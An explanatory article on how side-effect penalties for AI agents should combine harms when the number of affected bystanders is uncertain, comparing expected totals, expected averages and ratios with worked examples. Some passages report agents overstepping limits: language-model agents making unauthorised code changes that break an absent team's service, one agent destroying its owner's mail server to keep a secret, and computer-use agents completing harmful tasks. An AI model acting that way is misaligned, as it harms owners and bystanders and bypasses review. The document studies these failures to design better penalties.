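# Side-effect penalties when the number of affected agents is uncertain

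## How a side-effect penalty counts other agents

A side-effect penalty reduces an AI agent's reward when its actions cause harm outside its task. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The reward describes the task, such as crossing a room quickly, and the agent has no reason to protect anything the reward leaves out. If a vase stands on the shortest path, an agent rewarded only for speed will knock it over.

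Side effects can also harm people, either directly or by damaging things they depend on. A bystander is anyone other than the agent and its user whom an action may affect. Because a penalty is a single number, the designer must choose how to combine the harms to several bystanders. The two obvious ways are to add the harms or average them, and these can rank the same two actions in opposite orders. The choice is harder when the agent doesn't know how many bystanders there are, because the total depends heavily on that number while the average may hardly depend on it.

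### Reward, penalty and baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the usual form. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d

where r is the task reward, d measures how far the world has departed from a baseline, and β sets how much that departure matters. The subtraction leaves room for necessary damage. An agent making an omelette earns enough to pay for the broken eggs, while an agent that breaks a vase to save two steps does not.

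The baseline is the course of events against which the designer measures harm. The simplest candidate is the starting state, but it fails when things change on their own. In a toy sushi restaurant that Krakovna and colleagues built, an agent penalized for any departure from the starting state takes the dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this problem but creates another. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this baseline can also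 fail, since doing nothing while driving a car can cause a crash.

The number of affected agents enters the penalty through the measure d. One early measure depended only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline, so the penalty was the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with the average loss of reachability over all states of the environment. They treat their measure as one of a wider family that sums losses over any "sources of value", each with its own weight. In their measure, each state's weight is one divided by the number of states. When the set of states is fixed, this division only rescales the penalty, and adjusting β can offset that. But if the sum is over people and their number varies, the choice of weight matters, because a weight of one for each person gives the total loss, while a weight of one divided by the number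 of people gives the average.

### Totals and two kinds of average

Let hᵢ be the harm to individual i, meaning that person's loss relative to the baseline. Let N be the number of people the action affects, and M the number present, affected or not. The total harm H is the sum of the hᵢ. The average harm depends on the reference population, meaning the people counted in the denominator. Two natural choices give H/N, the mean harm among those affected, and H/M, the mean harm among everyone present.

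Suppose an agent can update a server with 1,000 account holders in two ways. Plan A harms ten of them by 8 units each. Plan B harms the same ten by the same amount and another ninety by 1 unit each.

| | Total harm (H) | Per person affected (H/N) | Per person present (H/M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 80 | 8 | 0.08 |
| Plan B | 170 | 1.7 | 0.17 |

Plan B is worse for ninety people and better for nobody, yet it gets a much lower penalty when harm is averaged over those affected, because the ninety small harms bring down the average of the ten large ones. Averaging over everyone present avoids this mistake but makes another. If the ten victims of Plan A were instead on a server with 100,000 account holders, the penalty would fall to a hundredth of what it was, although each of them would lose just as much. H/N is also undefined when N is zero, so the designer has to set it to zero by hand.

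### Two formulas from the same paper

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, wrote down reward functions of both kinds. Their agent finishes its task and leaves the world in a final state s′, which other agents then have to live with. A value function V gives the reward that somebody can expect to collect from a given state onward. Since the agent does not know what the others want, it works with a finite set of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. Equation 1 of the paper adds the following to the agent's own reward at the end, leaving aside a discount for delay:

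α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

The "caring coefficient" α₂ plays the same role as β. As written, the formula also rewards the agent for helping people. One variant caps each V at its value in the starting state, so that only losses count, and another uses only the worst case.

The probabilities sum to one, and the formula doesn't specify how many agents there are. Each V may belong to a different person, or all of them may be guesses about the same person. A weight of 0.25 can therefore mean that one of the four people present has that V, or that there is a one-in-four chance that the only person present has it. Averaging over people and taking an expectation over uncertainty about one person are the same operation in this formula. The sum falls by 5 whether one person loses 5 or ten thousand people each lose 5. To make the sum reflect the number of people, a designer must let each V stand for the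 combined value of everyone present. The paper also allows this, and the formula then gives an expected total.

Equation 4 gives every agent an index i, a separate set of possible value functions with their own probabilities, and a separate caring coefficient:

Σᵢ αᵢ · Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) · Vⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾(s′)

The inner sum handles uncertainty about what person i wants, and the outer sum handles how many people there are. With every coefficient at one, the penalty is 50 if ten people each lose 5, and 50,000 if ten thousand people do. The total weight on other people grows with their number, while the weight on the task stays the same. Setting each coefficient to one over the number of people turns the total back into an average. In a later restatement, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) let an index stand for a subgroup instead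 of a person. If each subgroup has one value function on the same scale as an individual's, a subgroup of three counts as much as a subgroup of three thousand, unless the coefficients adjust for size.

In an experiment in the conference version of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), an agent has used the only key to a mail room and must leave it somewhere. Of five other agents, two can enter the nearest room, four can enter a second room, and all five can reach a common area far away. The agent does not know which of the five will want a package next, so it gives each a probability of one fifth, and its extra reward is α₂ times the share of them who can reach the key. It leaves the key in the nearest room when α₂ is 1, in the second room when α₂ is 5, and in the common area when α₂ is 25.

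Suppose all five will want a package, and the designer adds up their interests with a coefficient of one each. The sum is five times the share, so the agent behaves as it did when α₂ was 5 and walks to the second room. With twenty-five people and the same pattern of access, it walks to the common area. Under the averaging formula with α₂ at 1, the agent leaves the key in the nearest room no matter how many people that locks out. Alamdari and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from their formula and results.

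The 2021 version also reports exact scores from Craft-World, a grid modelled on the game Minecraft. Two agents must each build a box, which requires wood, a hammer and the single key to a factory. Each step subtracts a point. Both agents act at the same time in this experiment, so the paper uses a variant of the indexed sum that adds up expected rewards step by step.

| Caring coefficient α₂ | First agent | Second agent | Together |
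|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent ignores the second, it leaves with the key, and the second agent loses 100 points for never finishing. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by one point and raises the second's by ninety, so the first agent returns it once the coefficient α₂ on the second agent's score exceeds 1/90. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent waits and lets the second go first, which only moves eight points from the first agent to the second.

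The threshold of 1/90 holds for one bystander. If ten bystanders each stood to lose 90 points, summing their losses would lower the threshold to 1/900, while averaging them would leave it at 1/90. If only one of the ten stood to lose 90 points and the others nothing, averaging would raise the threshold to 1/9. So a coefficient tuned with one bystander may not produce the same behavior when there are more.

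### Experiments with bystanders

Harm to bystanders occurs readily in experiments, including some that weren't designed to produce it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) placed a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and bystander each walk towards a goal that reappears elsewhere once they reach it. The researchers trained the assistant to help only the user. They then measured the bystander's empowerment, meaning how much the bystander's own actions over the next three steps influence where things end up, and compared it with the same measure beside an assistant that moves at random. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each level of ability, and tried two training objectives. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment beside the trained assistant.

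| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The range from 27 to 96% depends more on the assistant's objective than on its power. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-serving assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and suppresses them, whereas the other assistant already expects the bystander to wander. The percentages also depend on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped behind a box and the assistant never moves the box. This counts as a loss compared with a random assistant, which might have knocked the box aside, but it would not count as a loss compared with an assistant that does nothing.

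As a remedy, the researchers tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight. Of 106 layouts in which the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, the summed objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also substantially reduced the user's reward. The researchers warn that the method scales badly to several bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what each of them can do. With only one bystander, the total and average bystander empowerment are equal, so the experiment can't show which is better to use.

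Language-model agents do similar things in shared software. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) had pairs of such agents work on separate tasks in a shared code repository. One agent needs a change to a file the other owns. Such changes are supposed to go through a reviewer, who stops answering. The owner then often makes the change as a favour. In the "trap" tasks, the obvious change breaks an absent team's service, although a harmless alternative always exists. In the penalty condition, every agent in the channel loses ten points for each failed test of an absent team's service.

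Over 20 runs of ten trap tasks, all with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the harmful share of favours fell from 43.9% to 24.1% with the penalty. Agents also did favours in fewer tasks, down from 77.5% to 70.5%, so harmful favours fell from about 34 per hundred tasks to 17. It is unclear how much of this drop the penalty caused, because the agents in this condition also saw a running record of the damage. When Choudhury and colleagues gave agents detailed feedback but deducted nothing, the harmful share fell to 20.7% and favours rose to 87% of tasks, or about 18 harmful favours per hundred tasks. Without a penalty, the harmful share also varied widely between models, from zero to 75.2%.

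This penalty totals the failed tests and does not divide them by the number of teams or users. Four failing tests in a service with ten users therefore add four times as much to the agents' penalty as one failing test in a service with ten thousand users.

Little of the literature directly addresses whether to use totals or averages when the number of bystanders is unknown. Alamdari and colleagues give both formulas but don't compare them on this point, Yang and colleagues use one bystander throughout, and Choudhury and colleagues never vary how many people stand behind a test. Arguments about the choice have to be adapted from population ethics and decision theory, where most of the work is not about reward functions.

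### Why the number is often unknown

The number of affected agents matters for systems already in use. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces the guidance that the AI company Anthropic gives its Claude models, which lists "how many people are affected" among the factors that determine the weight of a potential harm. An agent can follow such guidance only to the extent that it can identify the people affected.

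Sometimes the people affected are out of the agent's sight. *SEAM* (2026) gave computer-use agents, which operate a machine through its screen, tasks that would hurt someone. When the decisive fact about that person was in an email the task did not require, the agents opened the email in at most 6% of runs and completed the harmful action in more than 92%. They stopped in eight of the nine runs in which they opened it. But even when the fact was on a page the agent had to visit, between 39% and 87% of one model's runs still ended in harm.

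An agent that acts on shared software can affect many people it has no way of seeing. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret, without considering that its owner would lose the use of the server too. An agent that overlooks the effect on its own owner is unlikely to count strangers accurately. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the illustrative case of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for other users. The agent can't tell from the service's replies whether there are forty of those users or four million. Some of them will be businesses with customers of their own, so the slowdown also affects people the service couldn't list.

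In all these cases the people already exist, and the agent does not know how many of them it will harm. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) offers a clear way to represent this, because it separates uncertainty about outcomes from the adding up of different people's harms. One representation it discusses gives each person on a fixed list a probability of suffering one unit of harm, and the expected total is the sum of these probabilities. If a thousand people each face a 1% risk, the expected total is 10 whether the risks are independent, so that about ten people suffer, or come from one shared fault that harms all thousand or none. N is uncertain in both cases, and far more so in the second, while M is a thousand in both. As long as M is known and no action changes it, dividing by M rescales every penalty equally, so the expected total and the expected average over everyone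 present rank all actions the same way.

When it is uncertain how many people will exist, M varies from case to case and perhaps with the agent's own choice, so dividing by it no longer rescales everything equally. For example, an agent that plans a housing development may influence whether two hundred or twenty thousand people ever live on the site, and polluted ground would harm whoever does. M also varies when an agent doesn't know how many people are on a server, but all of those people have lives in the baseline to compare with, whereas a resident who will exist only if the agent builds does not. The capped formula of Alamdari and colleagues requires a value for that resident in the starting state, so the designer has to choose one.

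## Expected total, expected average and the ratio of expectations

When the number of people affected varies across possible outcomes, an agent can compute average harm in two ways. It can take the expected value of harm per person, or it can divide the expected total harm by the expected number of people. The expected total itself is a third possible penalty. These three penalties can rank the same two actions differently, and even two that agree on the ranking can subtract very different amounts from the task reward.

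### The three definitions

Call each way things might turn out a case, and give each case a probability. In any one case an action does total harm H to N people, so the harm per head is A = H/N, which the designer sets to zero when nobody suffers harm. If E[ ] stands for the probability-weighted mean over all cases, the penalties are:

- Expected total penalty: E[H]
- Expected average penalty: E[A], which is E[H/N]
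- Ratio penalty: E[H] / E[N]

A designer who wants to average over everyone present puts M in place of N.

*Population Ethics under Risk* (Arrhenius and Stefánsson, 2022) defines the expected total and the expected average for human welfare. To calculate either, one values each possible population as if it were certain, multiplies that value by the population's probability and adds up the results. *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (Gustafsson and Spears, 2023) calls the expected average "ex-post" because the division by population size comes after the uncertainty has resolved. Both papers are about which prospects are better, not about reward functions. A designer can turn their formulas into penalties by replacing welfare with harm and having the agent prefer the smaller number.

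### One example in full

Action X is certain to harm 10 people by 2 units each. Action Y will probably harm 10 people by only 1 unit each, but it has a 1% chance of harming a million people by 3 units each.

| | Action X | Action Y |
|---|---|---|
| Likely case (99%) | 10 people, 2 each | 10 people, 1 each |
| Unlikely case (1%) | 10 people, 2 each | 1,000,000 people, 3 each |
| Expected number harmed | 10 | 10,009.9 |
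| Expected total penalty | 20 | 30,009.9 |
| Expected average penalty | 2 | 1.02 |
| Ratio penalty | 2 | about 3.0 |

For Y, the expected total is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 3,000,000 = 30,009.9. The expected average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02, which includes the harm of 3 per person but not the fact that a million people would suffer it. The ratio of expectations is 30,009.9 divided by the expected number of people affected, 10,009.9, or about 3. An agent that minimizes the expected average picks Y, while an agent that minimizes the expected total or the ratio picks X.

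X becomes a better choice than Y once the probability of the million-person case exceeds a threshold, which varies widely between the penalties. The threshold is about one in 300,000 under the expected total, about one in 100,000 under the ratio penalty, and one in two under the expected average.

The agent subtracts the penalty from its task reward, so the sizes of the penalties matter as well as their order. Suppose the designer sets the coefficient β so that X loses 20 points under every penalty. This requires a β of 1 for the expected total and 10 for the other two. Y then loses about 30,010 points under the expected total, 30 under the ratio penalty and 10.2 under the expected average. If Y earns 15 more points of task reward than X, an agent with the ratio penalty chooses Y, even though Y's penalty is higher.

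The ratio penalty can also reverse the order given by the expected total. If the million people would lose 1.5 units each instead of 3, Y's expected total is still about 15,010, compared with 20 for X. But Y's ratio penalty falls to about 1.5, below X's 2, because each of the million would lose less than each of X's ten victims.

### What separates the two averages

In every case, total harm is the number of people times the harm per head. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, so

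E[H] = E[N] · E[A] + Cov(N, A)

The covariance is the mean of (N − E[N]) × (A − E[A]). It is positive when people tend to suffer more in the populous cases, negative when they tend to suffer less there, and zero when harm per head has no such tendency either way. Dividing by E[N] gives the ratio penalty:

E[H] / E[N] = E[A] + Cov(N, A) / E[N]

For action Y, the covariance is about 19,800. Dividing it by the expected population of 10,009.9 gives 1.98, and adding the expected average of 1.02 gives the ratio of 3.0. The ratio penalty is also an average of harm per head over the cases, but it weights each case in proportion to its probability times its population. Y's million-person case therefore has a weight of 99.9%, although its probability is 1%.

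Medical statisticians face a similar problem in trials that assign whole hospitals, schools or villages to a treatment. In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) give an invented example with three groups of 10 participants, where the treatment effect is 5, and three groups of 100, where it is 1. The mean effect is 3 over groups and about 1.4 over participants. If the six groups were six equally likely cases, 3 would be the expected average and 1.4 the ratio of expectations. The covariance between group size and effect is −90, and dividing it by the mean group size of 55 gives the difference of about −1.6. Kahan and colleagues note that, for a difference in means, the two figures coincide unless the effect varies with group size, which is the same condition as a nonzero covariance. The parallel is imperfect because all six groups in a trial exist, while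 only one of an agent's possible cases comes true.

How an analyst defines an effect can change a study's conclusion. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* re-analyses a published trial and reports odds ratios from 1.38 to 1.83, depending on the definition (an odds ratio of 1 means no effect). The 1.83 result is statistically significant by the usual standard, but the 1.38 result is not.

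Kahan and colleagues warn that researchers can switch from one average to the other without noticing, by picking a method for its technical convenience. The same could happen in the code for a penalty. Suppose a program estimates harm by simulating a thousand cases. It estimates the expected average if it computes the harm per person in each case and then takes the mean across cases, but it estimates the ratio of expectations if it pools the people from all the cases and averages the harm over them.

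### Three ways harm can depend on the number

How far the penalties diverge depends on what an extra person does to the harm. The table gives the results for three simple patterns.

| Pattern of harm | Expected total | Expected average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of N people loses h | h · E[N] | h | h |
| N people share a fixed loss L | L | L · E[1/N] | L / E[N] |
| A fixed number k lose h each, among M present | k · h | k · h · E[1/M] | k · h / E[M] |

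If an outage is certain to harm at least one user of a service, and harms each user by one unit, the expected average and the ratio of expectations are both one unit. Only the expected total grows with the number of users.

Suppose an agent wastes 1,000 units from a fund that belongs in equal shares to either 10 people or 1,000, with even odds. Each person loses 100 units in the first case and 1 unit in the second, so the expected average loss is 50.5 units. Dividing the expected total loss of 1,000 units by the expected number of people, 505, gives only about 1.98 units.

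The gap is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. For any function whose graph curves upward, the mean of the function's values is at least as great as its value at the mean. The graph of 1/N drops steeply at first and then flattens out, so a straight line between two of its points lies above the curve. Halfway between 10 and 1,000 the line is at 0.0505 and the curve is at 0.00198. The covariance identity leads to the same result. Since N times 1/N is always 1,

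1 = E[N] · E[1/N] + Cov(N, 1/N)

and the covariance is negative, because 1/N falls whenever N rises. So E[N] · E[1/N] must exceed 1 unless N is certain.

The expected total is 1,000 however many people share the loss. A designer who thinks it is worse for ten people to lose 100 units each than for a thousand people to lose 1 each can build that into the measure of harm and still add up the harm across people. If harm equals the square of a person's loss, for example, the total is 100,000 for the ten people and 1,000 for the thousand.

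**A fixed number harmed among M present.** Plan A, the server update that harms ten account holders by 8 units each, does 80 units of harm on a server of any size. If the server is equally likely to have 1,000 or 100,000 account holders, the expected average over everyone present is 0.0404 and the ratio of expectations is about 0.0016. The expected average is again about 25 times the ratio.

As long as the agent's choice does not affect M, the ratio ranks all actions as the expected total does, even when M is uncertain. The expected average can rank them differently because it divides by a different M in each case. If two harms are equally likely, harming ten people only when the server is small adds a hundred times as much to the penalty as harming ten people only when it is large.

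### Unaffected people in the denominator

Including more people whom no available action affects makes ranking by average more like ranking by total. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves this for welfare. As the number of unaffected people grows, ranking populations by average welfare converges to ranking them by the sum of the amounts by which each person's welfare exceeds the unaffected people's average. A side-effect penalty measures harm instead of welfare, and unaffected people suffer none, so their average is zero and the sum is total harm.

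The theorem also gives the number of unaffected people that must be included for the average to rank the plans as the total does. Plan A causes ten large harms, and Plan B causes the same ten plus ninety small ones. Plan A has the lower total penalty, but Plan B has the lower penalty when harm is averaged over only the people affected. If the designer adds the same group of unaffected people to both denominators, the average penalties are equal when the group has 70 people, and Plan A's is lower when the group is larger.

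*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) considers a coin toss that decides whether one copy of a person exists or two. Each copy can buy a coupon that pays £1 if there are two. A buyer who maximizes the expected average gain among the copies will pay up to 50 pence. If the average also includes one outsider, the limit rises to about 57 pence, and with ten outsiders it is about 65 pence. As the number of outsiders grows, the limit approaches 67 pence, which is also the most that a buyer who maximizes the expected total would pay with no outsiders.

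In both results, the number of outsiders is the same in every case. An agent that is unsure how many people are on a server cannot assume this, so adding everyone on the server to the denominator may move its expected average further from the expected total.

### When the number is uncertain by a factor of ten

An agent may know the number of people only to within an order of magnitude or so. A common model for such estimates is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve. Suppose the median is 1,000 and the standard deviation is a factor of ten, so there is about a two-thirds chance that the number lies between 100 and 10,000.

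The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, σ is about 2.30 and the multiplier is about 14. With a median of 1,000 people, the agent's expected number is about 14,200, although the true number has a seven in eight chance of being lower. If each person would lose one unit, the expected total loss is about 14,200 units, compared with 1,000 at the median.

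The mean of 1/N exceeds its median by the same multiplier, since 1/N is lognormal with the same σ. Multiplying the two means gives

E[N] · E[1/N] = exp(σ²) ≈ 200

In this example, E[1/N] is therefore about 200 times 1/E[N]. If a loss of 1,000 units is shared equally, each person loses 1 unit at the median N. The expected average loss is about 14 units, and the ratio of expectations is about 0.07 units. A designer who tuned β for one formula and then used the other would make the penalty about 200 times too strong or too weak.

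The factor depends heavily on how wide the uncertainty is. When the standard deviation is a factor of two, E[1/N] is only 1.6 times 1/E[N], and when it is a factor of three, 3.3 times. The figure of 200 is also a little too high for a count of whole people, because the lognormal distribution gives some probability to fractions of a person. If every value below one counts as one, the factor is about 170. Some distributions with heavier tails have no finite mean, and then neither E[N] nor the expected total of a fixed harm per person is usable.

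### Thomas's ratio rule

There is a principled argument for the ratio penalty. In the talk *The Multiverse and the Veil*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas starts from two principles about choosing for other people's sake. The principle of person-based choice requires the same decision in two situations if every possible person faces the same options with the same chances in both. Statewise impartiality requires the same decision if the two situations contain the same pattern of outcomes in each case and differ only in who gets which outcome. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) presents such principles as a way of reducing uncertain choices to certain ones.

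Thomas shows that if a theory satisfies both principles, its verdicts when the outcome is certain determine its verdicts when the outcome is uncertain. To judge an uncertain action, we combine the people from all the possible cases into one imaginary population, with copies of each case in proportion to its probability, and evaluate that population as if it were real. For action Y, the population contains 99 copies of the ten people who each lose 1 unit and one copy of the million who each lose 3, for a total of 1,000,990 people and 3,000,990 units of harm.

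A designer who cares about total harm compares the totals of such crowds, which rank actions the same way as the expected total. A designer who cares about average harm compares their averages instead. For Y the average is about 3.0, which matches the ratio penalty rather than the expected average of 1.02. So if average harm is what matters under certainty, and both principles hold, the designer should use the ratio. Thomas does not recommend this. He tells the audience that he dislikes the average view and includes it as an illustration.

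Another of his illustrations is closer to a side-effect penalty. On the view that one should simply minimize harm, creating a person with a bad life counts as harm, but creating one with a good life does not reduce harm. The two principles then require minimizing expected harm. Any child might have a bad life, so having a child always carries some expected harm, and nothing offsets it. An expected total penalty that covers people who do not exist yet would have the same effect on an agent that plans housing. Each possible resident would add to the penalty, and only the task reward could justify building.

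The forum post *Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* derives the same arithmetic from the self-indication assumption, under which people should reason as though they were drawn at random from everyone who might have existed. If a coin toss created either one civilization or 99 of equal size, a person in one of them should be 99% confident that there are 99. The assumption multiplies the probability of each case by its population, which cancels the division by population in the average. But this is a poor reason for an agent to use the ratio penalty, because an agent's existence is hardly evidence about how many people have accounts on a server.

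### Where the ratio rule fails

Statewise dominance is the rule that an option better in every possible case is better overall. Arrhenius and Stefánsson illustrate it with two prospects for a woman called Ann. One certainly gives her a life of suffering, while the other gives her the same life in one case and an excellent life in the other. They see no reason to reject the rule when only people's welfare and the probabilities matter, and note that the classical theories of rational choice all include it, provided that the choice does not change how likely the cases are.

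The ratio rule violates this condition. In *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, Tarsney says the rule prevents cases with tiny populations from dominating the calculation, but he gives a counterexample with two equally likely cases. The example here uses his numbers, with harm in place of welfare.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 person loses 10 | 9 people lose 11 each |
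| Case 2 | 9 people lose 20 each | 1 person loses 21 |
| Expected total penalty | 95 | 60 |
| Expected average penalty | 15 | 16 |
| Ratio penalty | 19 | 12 |

Option 2 has the higher average harm in both cases (11 against 10, and 21 against 20), but the agent chooses it because its ratio penalty is lower, at 12 against 19. The penalty is lower because Option 2's nine people are in the case with the smaller losses, while Option 1's nine are in the case with the larger losses.

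A designer who cares about total harm may not mind, because option 2 has the lower expected total. Both options have an expected population of five, so the ratio ranks them the same way the expected total does. The example is more awkward for a designer who chose the ratio to keep average harm low, because the agent has picked the option with the higher average harm no matter what happens.

The ratio has a more serious flaw if its denominator counts only the people harmed. Suppose one action harms ten people by 1 unit each with 99% probability and by 3 units each otherwise. A safer action harms nobody in the first case and harms the same ten people by 2 units each in the second. The safer action does less harm in both cases, by the total and by the average, and its expected total is 0.2, compared with 10.2 for the first action. But its ratio penalty is 2, compared with only 1.02 for the first.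 Cases in which nobody is harmed add nothing to either the expected harm or the expected number harmed, so making an accident a thousand times less likely would not change the penalty for it. A designer who wants to use the ratio should therefore divide by the expected number of people present, M.

Gustafsson and Spears discuss another way to average, which they call ex-ante. Applied to harm, it takes each possible person's expected loss, given that the person is present, and averages these losses over all possible people. This method also violates statewise dominance, as their example shows when harm replaces welfare. There are again two equally likely cases. Under option A, Ann and Bob each lose 5 in the first case, and Bob alone is present and loses 1 in the second. Under option B, Ann alone is present and loses 6 in the first case, and both lose 2 in the second. Average harm is higher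 under B in both cases, but the ex-ante average is 3 for B and 4 for A. The ratio penalty is also wrongly lower for B, at about 3.3 compared with 3.7 for A.

If average harm is higher in every case, the expected average is higher too, so it cannot fail in this way. The same is true of the expected total when the designer measures each case by total harm.

### Matching the formula to the question

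The expected total is the right formula for a designer who wants to know how much harm an action will do in total, and who thinks a given harm to one person matters equally however many others there are. It is also practical, because the agent can estimate the expected harm to each person separately and add the results, even if it doesn't know which harms would happen together. Averages don't combine this way, since extra small harms can lower them, as in Plan B.

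The ratio suits a company that runs an agent in thousands of places and wants to know the average loss per person exposed to it. Over many independent deployments, the total harm divided by the total number of people approaches E[H]/E[M]. Kahan and colleagues recommend the corresponding average for a hospital trial that aims to reduce deaths, because it measures the effect on the whole population of patients. The ratio is a sound description of a fixed set of deployments, but it becomes risky as a penalty when the agent's choice can change M, since the agent can then lower the ratio by bringing in more people who suffer little or no harm.

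The expected average suits a designer who wants to weight each possible case only by its probability, however many people it contains. Kahan and colleagues describe a trial to reduce unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions, in which researchers may care about the prescribing habits of the average doctor and so give a doctor with ten patients as much weight as one with a hundred. A company might similarly judge an agent by its usual conduct at each client's site. But those doctors and clients all exist, and somebody has a reason to treat each of them as a unit. The possible sizes of an unknown crowd are not units of that kind, and weighting them only by probability makes one person's loss count for more when the crowd is smaller.

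## Why small populations dominate an expected average

Suppose a cleaning robot has to vent solvent fumes from an office building, and its occupancy sensor has failed. The building probably has 10,000 people in it, but there is a 1% chance that it is closed for a holiday and has only two guards inside. The robot can vent into the loading bay, which has one guard in it on holidays and nobody on working days, or into the stairwell, which is empty on holidays and has 40 people in it on working days. Anyone who breathes the fumes loses 1 unit.

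| | Loading bay | Stairwell |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday, 2 people present (1%) | 1 person harmed, average 0.5 | Nobody harmed |
| Working day, 10,000 present (99%) | Nobody harmed | 40 people harmed, average 0.004 |
| Expected total penalty | 0.01 | 39.6 |
| Expected average penalty | 0.005 | 0.00396 |

If the robot minimizes the expected average over everyone present, it vents into the stairwell. It almost certainly harms 40 people to avoid a 1% chance of harming one, and it would do the same with 50 people on the stairs.

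When one person loses 1 unit, the average loss over everyone present rises by 1/M, where M is the number of people present. A guard's loss raises the average by one half, 5,000 times more than an office worker's, which raises it by one ten-thousandth. A holiday is only 99 times less likely than a working day, so its low probability offsets only part of that difference. In general, a person's loss counts in proportion to p/M, where p is the probability of the case in which those M people are present. Harm to a guard would count for less than harm to an office worker only if the probability of a holiday were below about one in 5,000.

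### Tarsney's solipsism argument

Tarsney (2021) applies this mechanism to the most extreme case in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, which is about welfare, not penalties. The version of average utilitarianism he examines measures a world's value by the average lifetime welfare of every being with welfare that ever lives in it, including animals. The smallest such population is one, which is the actual number if solipsism is true and only oneself exists.

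He first estimates the population if solipsism is false. Counting only mammals, he assumes that 100 billion have been alive at any time in the last 66 million years and that each lives for about a year. This gives 6.6 × 10¹⁸ individuals, which he rounds down to 10¹⁸. One extra unit of welfare for one of them raises the average by 10⁻¹⁸.

Next he estimates the probability of solipsism. He argues that nobody should be more than 90% sure that common sense is right about the basic nature of the world, and that at most nine tenths of the remaining 10% should go to possibilities nobody has thought of. That leaves at least 1% for the known alternatives. Few of these are far more plausible than solipsism, so he considers any probability for it below one in a billion overconfident. He admits that this is guesswork, but the median answer in an informal poll he ran on social media was much higher, at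 1%.

He then imagines an average utilitarian called Ava, who gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others. The table shows how much each act raises average welfare.

| | Others exist | Only Ava exists | Expected increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help others | 10⁻¹² | 0 | about 10⁻¹² |
| Help herself | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 | about 10⁻⁹ |

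Ava gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion, so she is almost certain that helping others would do a million times more good than helping herself. Yet by her standard, helping herself has a thousand times the expected value, because her own interests count a billion times as much as anybody else's. Helping herself remains the better choice as long as she gives solipsism a probability above about 10⁻¹².

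Caspar Oesterheld had described the effect in a 2017 blog post, *The average utilitarian's solipsism wager*. Tarsney came across the post while revising his paper and credits it. The forum post *Weighing in solipsism* groups both arguments with a later one by Derek Shiller and traces all three to the same cause, that helping one individual counts for less as the number of others grows.

Averaging can distort beliefs as well as actions. In *Combining epistemic utilities*, Pruss (2025) considers someone who wants everyone's beliefs to be as accurate as possible on average. This person's own accuracy makes a large difference to the average if few people exist, but hardly any if many do. So the person has a reason to believe that few people exist, whatever the evidence. Pruss calls this result weird and names summing as the main alternative.

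### Replies to the argument

Tarsney treats solipsism as the extreme case of a wider problem. Suppose an average utilitarian is 99% confident that civilization will last and spread, so that at least 10⁵⁰ individuals will ever live, and assigns the other 1% to a total of only 10²⁰. The same benefit raises the average 10³⁰ times as much in the smaller world. Weighted by probability, it still matters 10²⁸ times more there, so she should act almost entirely as if the smaller world were the real one. Tarsney notes two complications. If the future is vast, people alive now may be able to benefit far more individuals, which could offset the smaller effect of each benefit. They may also be able to influence how many individuals there will be.

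The most obvious reply is to ignore very small probabilities, but that doesn't work in this case. A cutoff of one in a million would remove solipsism from Ava's calculation, but no sensible cutoff would remove a possibility with a 1% chance, which is also the chance of the robot's holiday.

Another reply is to keep the average but change the rule for handling risk. One such rule, the ratio of expectations, avoids the problem but violates statewise dominance. Tarsney offers no better rule and expects any departure from standard decision theory to have significant drawbacks.

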